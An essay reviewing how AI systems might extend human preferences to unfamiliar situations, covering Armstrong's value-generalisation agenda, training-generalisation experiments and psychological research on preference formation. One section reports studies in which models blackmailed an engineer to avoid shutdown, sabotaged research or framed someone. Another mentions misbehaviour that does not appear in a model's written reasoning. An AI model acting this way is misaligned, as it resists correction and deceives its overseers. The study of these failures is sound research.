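Armstrong's earlier research agenda, which groups preferences by similarity, shows why such questions are hard. It starts from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's mental model of the world that differ in only one respect. Examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong looks inside mental models because he had concluded that behaviour alone can't establish what someone prefers, even if we assume that the simplest explanation is right.

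The AI would first sort these preferences into types, including ordinary preferences about the world and preferences about which preferences to have, and then group and generalise them. A partial preference is easy to state because it holds everything else constant, but this also makes it hard to extend. The person who fears the alley is picturing streets, strangers and robbery, and a world without bodies or property may contain nothing that corresponds to that picture.

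In the first version of the agenda, Armstrong thought that standard machine learning should already be able to extend preferences in this way. A reader disagreed, citing their own wish for positive conscious experiences to exist. The reader had no way to tell which physical systems contain a conscious mind, and didn't see how machine learning could find out. Armstrong accepted that standard methods were not yet good enough, but placed the difficulty in an earlier part of the agenda, which connects a person's concepts to the physical world. That may be the right place for it, but a system then can't group preferences by similarity until it has solved much of the original problem.

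Even a preference that someone states clearly can be ambiguous if it concerns a distant situation. Armstrong imagines a rich person, X, and considers three statements about what X would want if poor:

- If X were poor, X would put spending before saving.
- X now believes that, if poor, X would put saving before spending.
- X now believes that, if poor, X would ask a personal accountant what to do.

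The belief about the accountant rests on a factual mistake, since poor people don't have personal accountants, so Armstrong discards it. The belief about saving is a real preference that X has now but would abandon on becoming poor. An AI that enforced it might leave X angry about the choices of a richer past self. X doesn't have the wish to spend now and may never have it. That wish could also depend on whether X became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. If an AI planned to satisfy whatever X would want later, it could influence those wants by choosing how X became poor.

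The hospital patient's case is even harder because she would have no preferences about her situation while permanently unconscious, so only her present judgement about it can guide the system. People can judge a less extreme change, such as a new disability, both before and after it happens, and the two judgements may conflict.

Armstrong doesn't settle which judgement should take priority. He wants a method that gives an acceptable result either way, and suggests that an AI should sometimes avoid the situation. For example, if it could copy people into computers but with significant losses, human flourishing might disappear, so it could avoid copying them instead of working out exactly which preferences apply to the copies. This is more selective than ranking everything unimaginable low. A future with spaceships and the same moral questions as today would still be acceptable, because it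 is unfamiliar but not morally ambiguous. However, the AI has to recognise moral ambiguity to follow this rule, and the patient's case seemed unambiguous under the measure that compared bodies.

### Armstrong's case for value generalisation

Armstrong (2026) combines these points into a broader argument about AI safety in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* and related posts from the same period. People state their goals in terms of features such as money, lives or happiness, not the underlying physics. Nobody can define these features for every possible future, so human values are underdefined in some of them. An optimiser will tend to move towards futures where the definitions fail, because it can get a high score there without producing what people wanted. He concludes that an AI needs value generalisation, the ability to extend values sensibly when its model of the world changes.

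The optimiser step is the same selection effect as before, applied to definitions instead of numerical errors. The effect is strongest when the system can reach many unusual outcomes and has to find the best one. A system that only had to find a satisfactory outcome, among options people already understand, would have less need to search unusual ones. Armstrong accepts that some limited designs work this way, but he objects that they are useful only for narrow tasks and that making them more useful brings the problem back.

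He also argues that extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. An AI can check a new physical theory against observations and drop a concept that is no longer useful, as biologists dropped the idea of a life force. No experiment shows whether an extension of "suffering" is correct, and an AI told to prevent suffering can't drop the concept just because it complicates predictions.

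Armstrong suggests studying how people deal with such cases, which he breaks down into three steps:

1. They notice that the situation doesn't fit their usual concepts.
2. They work out which concepts do apply, and whether they need a new one.
3. They weigh those concepts to reach a verdict, and keep any new concept that seems likely to be useful again.

He thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts but weaker at choosing them. By leaving out the central facts, a writer can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or make slavery sound ideal. A model that reasons well from such a description will still reach the wrong verdict.

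Noticing the misfit would be useful even if the AI couldn't resolve it, because the AI could stop and ask for help. A person who learns that the patient will never wake up can see that knowing she is "alive" is no longer enough to judge the outcome, even though nothing else about her body is unusual.

As an illustration, Armstrong adapted the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model identified the resemblance to the original story but still classified the fellow as clearly human, and its answer did not include the possibility that he was a chicken.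 This is weak evidence because it comes from a single prompt, "fellow" usually means a person, and Armstrong, who admits that the wording is misleading, does not report testing how many people would notice the trick.

### The critics' replies

Armstrong expects that current types of language model will not develop this ability, though he says his research plan doesn't depend on that. Several critics think more capable AI may acquire it without special effort. Responding to the CoinRun results, one argued that any AI able to do science must notice when its model no longer fits, list the remaining hypotheses and find an experiment to distinguish between them. In CoinRun, such an AI would see that "get the coin" and "go right" were both possible goals and ask someone which was correct. The critic added that an AI that couldn't do this would be much less dangerous.

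Another critic pointed out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Their values should therefore extend to about as wide a range of situations as people's do, and the models should become uncertain roughly where people would, unless later training spoils this. The critic added that people behave less reliably when nobody is watching, and that models might copy this too.

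Armstrong's main answer is that an AI may know what people would want without making that its goal. This is important for whether an AI is safe, but less important for extrapolating preferences, where the task is to predict. The critics have a strong argument about that task, since a better model of people should be better at predicting how they would extend a concept. But a model can't learn people's answers from their writing if people have not yet worked them out.

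An earlier critic of Armstrong's research agenda raised a different problem: two descriptions of a preference can agree today and conflict later. Someone may want to be healthy, or may want each organ to keep working as it does now. With current medicine, these wishes lead to nearly the same choices. But if artificial bodies become possible, someone who wants health might accept one, while someone who wants to keep her organs would refuse. A system that learns to predict behaviour more accurately might move towards the more detailed description and extend it in ways the person would reject.

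In reply, a commenter proposed that the system should find every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, create examples for which these extensions give different answers, and ask people about them. This is close to what Aligned AI did in CoinRun. The critic doubted that people's answers would be reliable, because people often contradict themselves about remote possibilities, and those who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about unusual ones. The proposal therefore works best for futures that are new but still easy to describe. Armstrong also worries about his own plan, because he expects research on extending values to make AI systems more capable in general. He would prefer this to happen while they are still fairly weak.

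### How far training on values carries

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about which lessons carry over to distant cases. These experiments test how the models behave, not how well they predict a person's preferences, but developers face a similar problem because they can't train a model on every situation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. They then generated new refusals in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning. Finally, they tried a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They averaged misbehaviour rates over three tests, which cover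 blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

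The advice data was much less like the tests but worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size. It also generalised better. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

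Surface similarity to the test was therefore a poor guide to how useful an example would be. A better explanation seems to be that reasons apply more widely than the actions they support. Two comparisons support this more directly than the success of the advice data, which differed from the refusals in several ways. Adding ethical reasoning to the refusals lowered the rate from 15% to 3%, although the dilemmas were of the same kind and the AI refused in every example. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%, so advice about dilemmas was not enough alone.

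Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and they caution that a rate of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a similar experiment that had less success. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in fictional scenarios, a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

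On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples at the top. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both scored at least as high as the third copy. When the models worked as agents, their averages did not differ significantly. These documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so giving reasons doesn't guarantee that a lesson will carry over. The difference from Anthropic's results might come from the content of the documents or from the training that followed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

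Anthropic's later assessment was more cautious than *Teaching Claude Why*. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that generalised unusually far. Lindsey's team now aims to use models' internal activity to anticipate the effects of training and to catch misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. The second aim has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

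## Whether a similarity measure can model how preferences form

A system can predict a preference without reproducing how it forms. A stronger claim is that people themselves form new preferences by comparing unfamiliar outcomes with familiar ones, much as a Gaussian process does. If so, a system with the right similarity measure would reproduce how preferences form as well as predict them. Several experiments support part of this claim, but others show that preferences also depend on things that a fixed measure of similarity between outcomes leaves out.

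### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. According to the law, the chance that someone extends a fact about one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two things in "psychological space", a map on which things people treat as alike lie close together.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, restate the reasoning behind the theory. Suppose someone eats an unfamiliar berry and feels ill. She assumes that harmful berries occupy some region of her psychological space, but she doesn't know its location or size. If the region is a stretch of length *s* along one dimension, and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, a second berry at distance *d* from the first is also harmful with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than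 *s*.

If lengths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the average probability is 0.42 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at a distance of 2 and 0.08 at a distance of 3, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If the probability of each length *s* is instead proportional to *s* × e^(−*s*/μ), the average at distance *d* is exactly e^(−*d*/μ), which is Shepard's exponential.

This curve drops sooner than the squared exponential kernel that many Gaussian processes use. When μ and the length-scale are both 1, the exponential falls to 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, while the squared exponential stays above 0.99.

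The curve also changes as the person learns more. If a second berry at a distance of 1 makes her ill too, the region must be longer than 1, and the probability that a berry at a distance of 2 on the same side will make her ill rises from 0.17 to 0.40. If the second berry is harmless, that probability falls to zero, because the region has no gaps.

Most of the early evidence for the law came from simple stimuli such as colours and shapes. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested it with photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They told 2,406 people that the item in one photograph had a certain enzyme, and asked how likely the item in another was to have it too. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from technical knowledge. They compared the 390,819 answers with 214,200 similarity ratings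 from an earlier study.

| Category | Correlation between similarity and generalisation | Variation in generalisation explained by an exponential | By a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.71 | 52% | 50% |
| Fruits | 0.55 | 32% | 30% |
| Vegetables | 0.36 | 20% | 18% |

The exponential curve fitted better than the straight line in every category, but only by about two percentage points. A quadratic curve fitted almost as well. Marjieh and colleagues calculated the distances from the same answers they plotted against those distances, so this part of the study tests the shape of the curve. The correlations in the first column are a better test of whether similarity predicts generalisation, because they compare two separate sets of judgements. They are strong for animals but weak for vegetables.

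Having an enzyme is also a matter of fact, whereas a preference is not. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether people would generalise other properties in the same way. Two vegetables that look alike might well share an enzyme, but someone choosing what to eat may care more about taste than appearance.

### Valuing foods that nobody has tasted

The neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens (2013) studied new preferences more directly. They invented 13 foods, each a combination of two familiar ones, such as tea jelly, olives with strawberries, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen volunteers saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. They chose between pairs of the foods in a brain scanner, and an auction afterwards measured how much each food was worth to them.

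The researchers tested whether people value a new food by recalling its ingredients. They used the fact that brain cells tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. If imagining tea jelly involves the memory of tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker right after tea than after avocado.

In the first third of the experiment, the response was indeed weaker in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people value things. The effect faded as the volunteers repeatedly imagined the foods. It was also smaller in a second group of 19 people who had tasted each combination once. People seem to assemble a value from memories when they lack a more direct one, and soon replace it. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, a review of related research, describes this as constructing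 value "on the fly".

After imagining tea jelly, volunteers also had a weaker brain response to tea when it followed jelly than when it followed an unrelated food. The effect was larger in people who valued the new foods more, with correlations of 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus. Barron and her colleagues interpret this as a new link between two memories, though they accept that the exact mechanism is uncertain. If they are right, valuing tea jelly changed the similarities themselves by making tea and jelly more alike in the brain.

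These results show which memories people draw on, but not how people combine them. A weighted average of how much someone likes olives and how much they like strawberries must fall between the two, but many people who like both would not want them together. Being an ingredient of a new food is also different from being similar to it.

### Searching for reward

Charley Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a complete model of how people use similarity. In the largest version of their task, participants saw a grid of 121 tiles, each hiding a number of points, and could uncover only some of the tiles. Nearby tiles tended to have similar values, so a participant who found a good tile could guess that its neighbours were good too.

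The researchers compared 27 models of how people chose the next tile. The best one used a Gaussian process to predict the points on every tile, then gave each tile the score

score = predicted points + β × uncertainty

where β is how much the person values exploring. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, a press release on the study, calls the second part "curiosity". It is the reverse of the penalty for uncertainty that makes an AI system more cautious. Exploring makes sense in a game where a bad tile costs little, but much less sense for a patient whose treatment can't be undone.

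People generalised over shorter distances than the real pattern of rewards justified. The researchers found that this could sometimes help, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. In a later experiment, the same kind of model described how people searched when options differed in their features instead of their positions. In another, it described how people generalised across a network, where similarity depended on the links between points.

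This is the strongest evidence that people use something like a kernel. But the participants already knew they wanted points and only had to find out where the points were. The model therefore explains how someone learns which options serve an existing goal. A person deciding whether she would want to live with artificial organs may also have to work out what she wants.

### Value that spreads by association

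Things can also gain value without resembling anything valuable. In an experiment by Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy (2012), participants saw pictures in pairs, one picture after the other. Later, some of the second pictures came with a monetary reward, while the first pictures did not appear. When participants then chose between first pictures, they tended to prefer those whose partners had brought a reward. The strength of this bias varied considerably, and it was stronger in people who showed more of the relevant hippocampal activity during the reward stage.

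The first pictures showed things such as faces and scenes, and the second were abstract images, so a measure of appearance would put paired pictures far apart. We can fix this by counting two pictures as close if the person has seen them together. The network experiment used a similar idea. But someone who saw the same pictures in different pairs would need a different measure, so the measure has to include part of each person's history.

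### When another option changes the choice

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. Flat A is ten minutes from work and costs $2,000 a month, and flat B is forty minutes away and costs $1,400. A rental agent then adds flat C, which is fifteen minutes away and costs $2,100. Flat C is worse than A in both respects, so nobody has a good reason to choose it over A, but it is closer to work than B.

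In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an inferior option can make people more likely to choose the option that beats it, which is known as the attraction effect. They gave 153 students choices in six categories, including cars, restaurants and beer. On average, the addition raised the better option's share of choices by several percentage points.

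Even if choices are noisy, a fixed utility for each flat can't produce the attraction effect, in which adding C makes people more likely to choose A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard noisy model Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where *U* is the option's utility and β measures how consistently the person chooses. If A and B each have a utility of 1, C has a utility of 0 and β is 1, adding C lowers the chance of choosing A from 50% to 42%.

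The result is also hard to explain if similar options simply compete with each other, because C should then take most of its votes from A, the flat it most resembles.

Later replications were mixed. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that the effect usually appeared when numbers described the options, but was much harder to produce with pictures or direct experience. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should not appear when people already have strong preferences or fail to notice that one option is worse in every respect.

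That reply weakens the effect as an objection to predicting settled preferences, but the objection still mostly applies to preference formation, where people have no strong preference yet. Even so, the low success rate suggests that an irrelevant option often makes little difference. Tversky's similar claim that a third item changes which two countries people find alike has also replicated poorly.

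### Arbitrary numbers and the order of experience

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tested whether an arbitrary starting price affects how much people will pay. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Each student then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

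The offers were still consistent with one another. For example, almost every student would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. In other experiments, participants said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first amount affected their answers, but they consistently asked for more money to listen for longer. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People seem to know roughly how outcomes compare, even when they have little idea what each is worth in money.

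A similarity measure could capture the coherent part of a person's preferences. If she has said how much she must be paid to hear a thirty-second noise, a measure based on duration can help predict what she will ask for forty seconds. It can't predict the first price, because that depended on a number unrelated to the noise.

The order of the suggested amounts also mattered. When participants heard three different noises with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, or the same amounts in reverse, the first amount had more influence than the later ones. A Gaussian process would give the same prediction in either order, because rearranging the judged cases reorders K, k∗ and y in the same way and leaves k∗ᵀK⁻¹y unchanged.

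Replications have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found much weaker anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect. So an initial number probably influences valuations, but the difference between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

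### Preferences that depend on the question

Preference reversals are better established. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered them in 1971 by asking people about pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people who choose the safe bet put a higher price on the risky one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) designed experiments to rule out explanations such as a lack of real incentives, but the reversals persisted.

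A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they name a price for a bet, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already hold.

Some preferences don't depend on how we ask about them. Someone who has been allergic to peanuts since childhood will avoid them whether we ask her to choose a meal or to price one. Construction matters more when the choice is unfamiliar or involves a trade-off the person has never had to make, which are often the cases where an AI system would need to extrapolate.

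Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling this construction in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as whether each is helpful or beautiful. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context. Finally, she decides. She may be unable to complete the second stage if the values have no common scale, as in Fleisher's example of the two careers.

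They also argue that a standard such as helpfulness has to be inferred rather than looked up as a feature of the act. To judge whether an act helped someone, we have to infer what that person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. Two identical acts, such as opening a door, can therefore differ completely in helpfulness. A measure that compares acts directly would need to make the same inference before it could compare their helpfulness.

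### The argument from context and history

Together, these findings support an argument against treating a fixed similarity measure as a model of preference formation:

1. A fixed measure gives each pair of outcomes one number. Combined with a set of judged cases, it gives each new outcome one predicted utility.
2. That prediction is the same whichever other options are available, however someone asks the question and whatever the order of the person's earlier experiences.
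3. People's preferences sometimes depend on all three.
4. A fixed measure therefore can't be a complete model of how people form preferences.

The experiments support the third step to different degrees. Preference reversals are strong evidence that the question asked affects the preference people express, while the evidence for the effects of extra options and arbitrary numbers is weaker. The argument requires only that some of these effects are real, but their size determines how often they would make a prediction wrong.

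A similarity method already uses some of a person's history, so showing that preferences depend on history is not enough to show that the method cannot model how they form. The same measure gives different predictions for a person who has judged more cases, just as the harmless second berry changed the forecast for a third. The problem arises when preferences depend on the order of a person's experiences, or on experiences that are not judgements of any outcome, such as writing down a social security number.

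A defender of similarity could add the missing information to the description of each outcome. The measure would then compare "flat A, offered alongside B and C, to someone who has just seen a high price" with other situations described in the same detail. Such a measure can fit any of the results, since it can always place two situations that lead to different preferences far apart. But like defining distance by the difference in utility, this approach describes the results only after we know them.

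The number of situations also becomes enormous. For example, there are about 37 quadrillion ways to watch ten out of fifty films in order. Nobody could collect judgements for more than a tiny fraction of them, so the designer needs a rule for deciding which histories are alike. That rule would have to be a theory of learning, because it would have to describe how experience changes people.

A very simple theory of this kind updates a value after each experience:

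new value = old value + α × (experience − old value)

Suppose a café's value starts at 0, α is 0.5, and a good visit counts as 1 and a bad visit as 0. A good visit followed by a bad one takes the value to 0.5 and then to 0.25, while a bad visit followed by a good one takes it to 0 and then to 0.5. We could build a table of distances between visit histories that reproduces these numbers, but we couldn't use it to find the value for a history we had left out. The rule gives a value for every history, so the explanation comes from the rule rather than the distances.

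### What is left for similarity

One can reply that the theory of learning still needs similarity, because the rule for the café doesn't cover a second café that the person has never visited. If the two cafés have a similarity of 0.8, we can change the second café's value by 0.8 times each change in the first's. The second café's value then ends at 0.2 if the good visit comes before the bad one, or at 0.4 if the bad visit comes first. Similarity thus extends the learning rule's order effect to a café the person hasn't tried.

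I think this reply is right, and Wu's experiments support it, because a model that spread rewards to nearby tiles predicted people's choices better than the competing models. Similarity may also help explain the attraction effect in a different way, by affecting which comparison a person makes, without any value carrying over from one flat to the other. Flat C is easy to compare with A because the two are so alike, and A is clearly better. B is harder to compare with either of them, so the person ends up with a simple reason to choose A.

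However, the similarity measure in such a theory may itself result from learning. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* shows that a network can produce an approximately exponential curve without a built-in formula. The network represents each item by its features and by every pair of its features. If items have five features each, two items that match on all five share 15 of these features and pairs. The number shared falls to 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 as the number of matching features drops from four to zero. When the network learns something about one item, the effect on other items falls off in the same way, steeply at first and then more slowly.

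Shepard's law could therefore be correct even if people have no stored measure of similarity. In that case, a designer who derived a measure from people's answers would have a summary of what those people had learned so far. The summary would be useful as long as further learning did not change it much.

### Values as concepts with a feeling attached

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala, whose account of human values centres on learning, objects in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) that a utility function does not model how values change or how people extend them to new circumstances. For example, American landowners traditionally owned the space above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this impractical, and Congress declared the airways public. A list of earlier preferences about land would not have been enough to make this decision, because it depended on why people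 wanted to own land and what they would lose if planes flew over it.

In his account, the brain groups situations that have led to similar rewards, and each group becomes a concept. The concept carries a good or bad feeling, which people experience as valuing it. Someone who was attacked in a street may come to fear the street, and later invitations to go there.

Outcomes can be emotionally similar without looking alike. The death of a parent and the loss of a treasured possession have few physical features in common, but both can cause sadness because the person sees each as the loss of something valued. Sotala also points to DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it came to represent some screens with similar values as close together even though they looked different, and some with different values as far apart even though they looked alike. The system learned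 this measure of similarity along with the values.

The feeling attached to a concept also depends on context. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats that are short of salt want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. This is a problem for a fixed similarity measure, because the taste is identical to one the rat has already rejected, and for the café rule, because no new experience has raised the value of salt. The rat's brain must recalculate that value from the state of its body.

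Sotala suggests that an AI could deal with an unfamiliar scenario by simulating how much reward a person would get from living in it. This would work for a new food, but it is less suitable for the hospital patient, because permanent unconsciousness would give the simulation no good or bad experience to count. Sotala's safeguard of checking a plan against the person's present values would be more useful in her case.

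He accepts that the account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It still matters for extrapolation, because working through one dilemma may weaken the intuitions a person decides against, which can change how they resolve the next. Two people who started with the same values could therefore reach different conclusions by considering the same dilemmas in a different order.

In a later online discussion, he added that concepts also vary with the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, while sailing between two others. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, because they were used to maps seen from above. The navigators found those maps just as hard to understand. The two groups divided up the same sea differently, so a similarity measure learned from one group would have worked poorly for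 the other.

Another participant replied that people's values influence which concepts they use, but there may be only a few natural ways to group things. Different methods of clustering points on a graph, for example, might find six clusters or three, but rarely something halfway between. If this is true of outcomes, a designer would only have to work out which of a few similarity measures a person is using. Sotala's example shows that people's concepts differ, but it doesn't show how many alternatives there are.

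### Learning new dimensions of similarity

In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, the philosophers Hayley Clatterbuck and Hunter Gentry describe how learning could change a similarity space. In their account, the dimensions of the space are the features by which someone compares things, and learning can merge, replace or add to these dimensions.

The simplest case is merging two dimensions into one. If every tall animal someone has encountered was heavy, she could replace height and weight with a single dimension of bulk. She could then no longer represent a tall animal that weighs very little.

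Replacing the feature used to compare outcomes can make dissimilar outcomes similar. Suppose someone is comfortable in a room at 21°C and equally unhappy in rooms at 10°C and 32°C. The two unpleasant rooms differ the most in temperature. If we replace temperature with the square of its distance from 21, both unpleasant rooms get 121 and the comfortable room gets 0, so the unpleasant rooms are identical by this measure.

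Adding a dimension can solve the earlier prisoner problem. Let going free be +1 and staying in prison −1, and let innocence be +1 and guilt −1. The good outcomes are an innocent person going free and a guilty one staying in prison, and no straight line separates them from the two bad ones. Clatterbuck and Gentry discuss a puzzle with the same structure, and adding a third dimension equal to the product of the first two can solve it. For the prisoners, this product is +1 for both good outcomes and −1 for both bad ones, which makes it the earlier feature "gets what he deserves".

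On the original two dimensions, an innocent person going free is closer to a guilty person going free (a distance of 2) than to a guilty person staying in prison (2.8). If the new dimension counts three times as much as the others, the first distance grows to 6.3 while the second stays at 2.8. The person now treats the two just outcomes as alike, so her earlier similarity judgements would mislead a system that still relied on them.

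Words can cause similar changes. In an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, people learned to approach one kind of imaginary alien and flee from another. Those who also heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster and more accurately, with the same amount of practice. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and in another experiment Russian speakers were quicker than English speakers to tell apart two shades with different Russian names. A new word such as "burnout" might similarly change how someone compares jobs, though these experiments did not test preferences.

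Clatterbuck and Gentry offer their account to explain how such learning is possible. It is less useful for predicting what a particular person will learn, because many new dimensions would separate the same two groups. As with the prisoners, the right choice of dimension depends on preferences that an AI system may not know yet.

### Whether prediction requires a model of formation

A similarity measure can often predict preferences without modelling how they form. A film recommender need not represent how someone came to enjoy comedies to predict that she will like a new one. With enough examples, a system can even predict effects of context without a theory of them. A model trained on thousands of choices between flats could learn that people are sometimes more likely to choose a flat when a third, inferior to it, is also available.

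Such a model becomes less reliable when the process that formed the preferences changes. If people in the training data first met each option through friends, their reactions may differ from those of people who first meet it through an AI system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue similarly that we are unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse unless we know the reasons behind them. Language models may have learned many of these reasons from human writing, so a designer might not have to write out a theory of how preferences form, but the system would still need to have learned one in some form.

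The need is greatest when the system itself influences how preferences form. An AI assistant may decide which options a person sees, in what order and with what suggested price. In the café example, the same two visits produced a value of either 0.25 or 0.5. If the assistant arranges the visits, it can't treat either number as a preference the person already had. An assistant scored on the accuracy of its predictions would also have an incentive to choose the order that made them come true.

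Sotala regards some of this flexibility as an opportunity. If a person's values could develop in several directions, an AI might nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided that she approves in light of her present values. To ask for that approval honestly, the AI would have to tell her where each direction leads, which requires a model of how her preferences would form and not only a prediction of her final preference.

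A designer can at least check whether how preferences form matters in a particular case. The system could ask different groups of similar people about the same outcome, varying the description, the order and the alternatives. If nearly everyone gives the same answer each time, as they might for permanent unconsciousness once they understood it, a good similarity measure may be enough to predict that answer. If 60% accept an outcome after one description and 30% after another, a single predicted utility would hide how much the answer depends on the description.
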